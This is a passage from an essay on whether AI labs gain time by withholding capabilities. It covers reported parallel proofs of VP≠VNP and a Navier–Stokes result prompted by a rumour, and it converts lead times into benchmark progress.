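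Secret results distort the table in ways that are harder to correct. DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper but didn't publish it for another year. If the table recorded when a rival had the capability, the first row would be about seven months instead of 14.5. A capability that a company kept completely secret can't appear in the table, though it might be the most successful example of withholding.

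More cases would reduce the effect of chance variation but wouldn't fix these problems. A better comparison would use capabilities that one developer showed to the same rivals at about the same time, but in different amounts of detail. Even that comparison could mislead, because companies decide how much to reveal partly by how easily they think others could copy a result.

### Two proofs in four hours

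Mathematics provides clearer evidence that laboratories often work in parallel. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different, as Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Anthropic's manuscript appeared on GitHub at 5:43 a.m. Beijing time on 24 November, and OpenAI's appeared 3 hours and 47 minutes later, at 9:30 a.m.

The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant has some minus signs. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it for an $n \times n$ grid eventually exceeds every polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$.

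According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the companies proved different lower bounds on the number of steps:

$$\text{Anthropic: } e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} \qquad \text{OpenAI: } e^{c(\log n)^{5/4}}$$

where $c$ is some positive constant, not necessarily the same in both. A polynomial $n^k$ equals $e^{k\log n}$, where $\log n$ has the power 1. Both proofs have a power greater than 1, so both settle the conjecture, but Anthropic's result is stronger.

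OpenAI almost certainly didn't get its proof from Anthropic's manuscript. It published about 440,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and writing them between the two postings would have required a rate of more than 1,900 lines a minute. Thousands of AI agents might manage that, but OpenAI would have had little reason to prove a weaker result than the one it was copying. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs also differ in some key steps. But Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar on a first reading, since both compress the problem in some way and then use diagonalization, a classic method for constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

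Anthropic would therefore have gained very little time by staying silent. If OpenAI was going to publish that day anyway, news of the theorem would have been delayed by less than four hours. OpenAI may instead have hurried out a finished manuscript when it saw Anthropic's, in which case silence could have delayed the announcement by longer, though not the discovery itself.

The proofs may still have had a common cause. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that on 26 October both companies announced that they had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another famous conjecture about how hard some problems are for computers. Companies can choose when to announce a result, so the shared date is weak evidence that they made the discovery at the same time. Still, each company knew from late October that the other could solve major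 problems in the theory of computation, and this may have led both to try VP and VNP next. If so, each might have started later without the earlier announcements, even though neither copied the other's proof.

### When a rumour starts the work

The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 is a clearer case of a company reacting to a rival. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI proved that it can, using about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems, and a dispute followed over how OpenAI's work began.

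Sam Altman has acknowledged that OpenAI began the effort after hearing a rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote.

The companies disagree about what else OpenAI took from the other side. Altman said the two approaches appeared to be different. OpenAI said it had not accessed Buckmaster's or Alpöge's user data while working on the proof. It said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. The Next Web reports that Buckmaster gave a different account of how the work started, which OpenAI denies.

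The rumour affected OpenAI's decision to try, however that dispute is resolved. The problem carried a $1 million prize, so OpenAI already knew that it existed and was important. OpenAI learned from the rumour that current AI models might be able to solve something that hard. This feasibility signal reached OpenAI without any public demonstration, much as talk of Claude had in 2022.

OpenAI needed less than four days once it had started, so Anthropic could not have gained much time by hiding its methods. Staying silent could have gained more time only by keeping OpenAI from trying the problem, and nobody knows how long that would have lasted. OpenAI might have tried it a week later for its own reasons, or not for months.

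### How much progress fits in a month

The times in the table fall partly because progress sped up. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year (about 0.5 a month) for models without extended reasoning, and by 14 points a year (about 1.2 a month) after the first o1 models appeared in September 2024.

At those rates, the 11.7 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus correspond to 5.9 points of progress, and the 4.3 months between o1 and R1 correspond to 5.0 points. The second gap is little more than a third as long but represents nearly as much progress. Actual progress was uneven, however. The highest public score barely moved in the year after GPT-4, so a rival that fell a year behind then had less to catch up on than the average rate implies.

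If the pace doubles again to 28 points a year, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it might, a one-month lead will be worth 2.3 points instead of 1.2. A developer that delays a rival by a month will then leave it 2.3 points below where it would have been on any given date. But the rival will also be improving twice as fast, so if it is 7 points behind the leader's current model, it will reach that level in three months instead of six.

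The value of the extra month also depends on what the developer uses it for. If AI doubles the pace of both capabilities research and safety research, six months of safety work takes three, and a shorter delay is enough. But some precautions, such as passing a law, would take about as long as before, and models would improve twice as much in that time.

This makes delays from different years hard to compare. Anthropic may have delayed ChatGPT by eleven weeks, which equals about 1.3 points of progress if the frontier was already rising by 6 points a year in 2022. Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks in November 2026, which equals 1.6 points at 14 points a year, or 3.2 if that pace has doubled.
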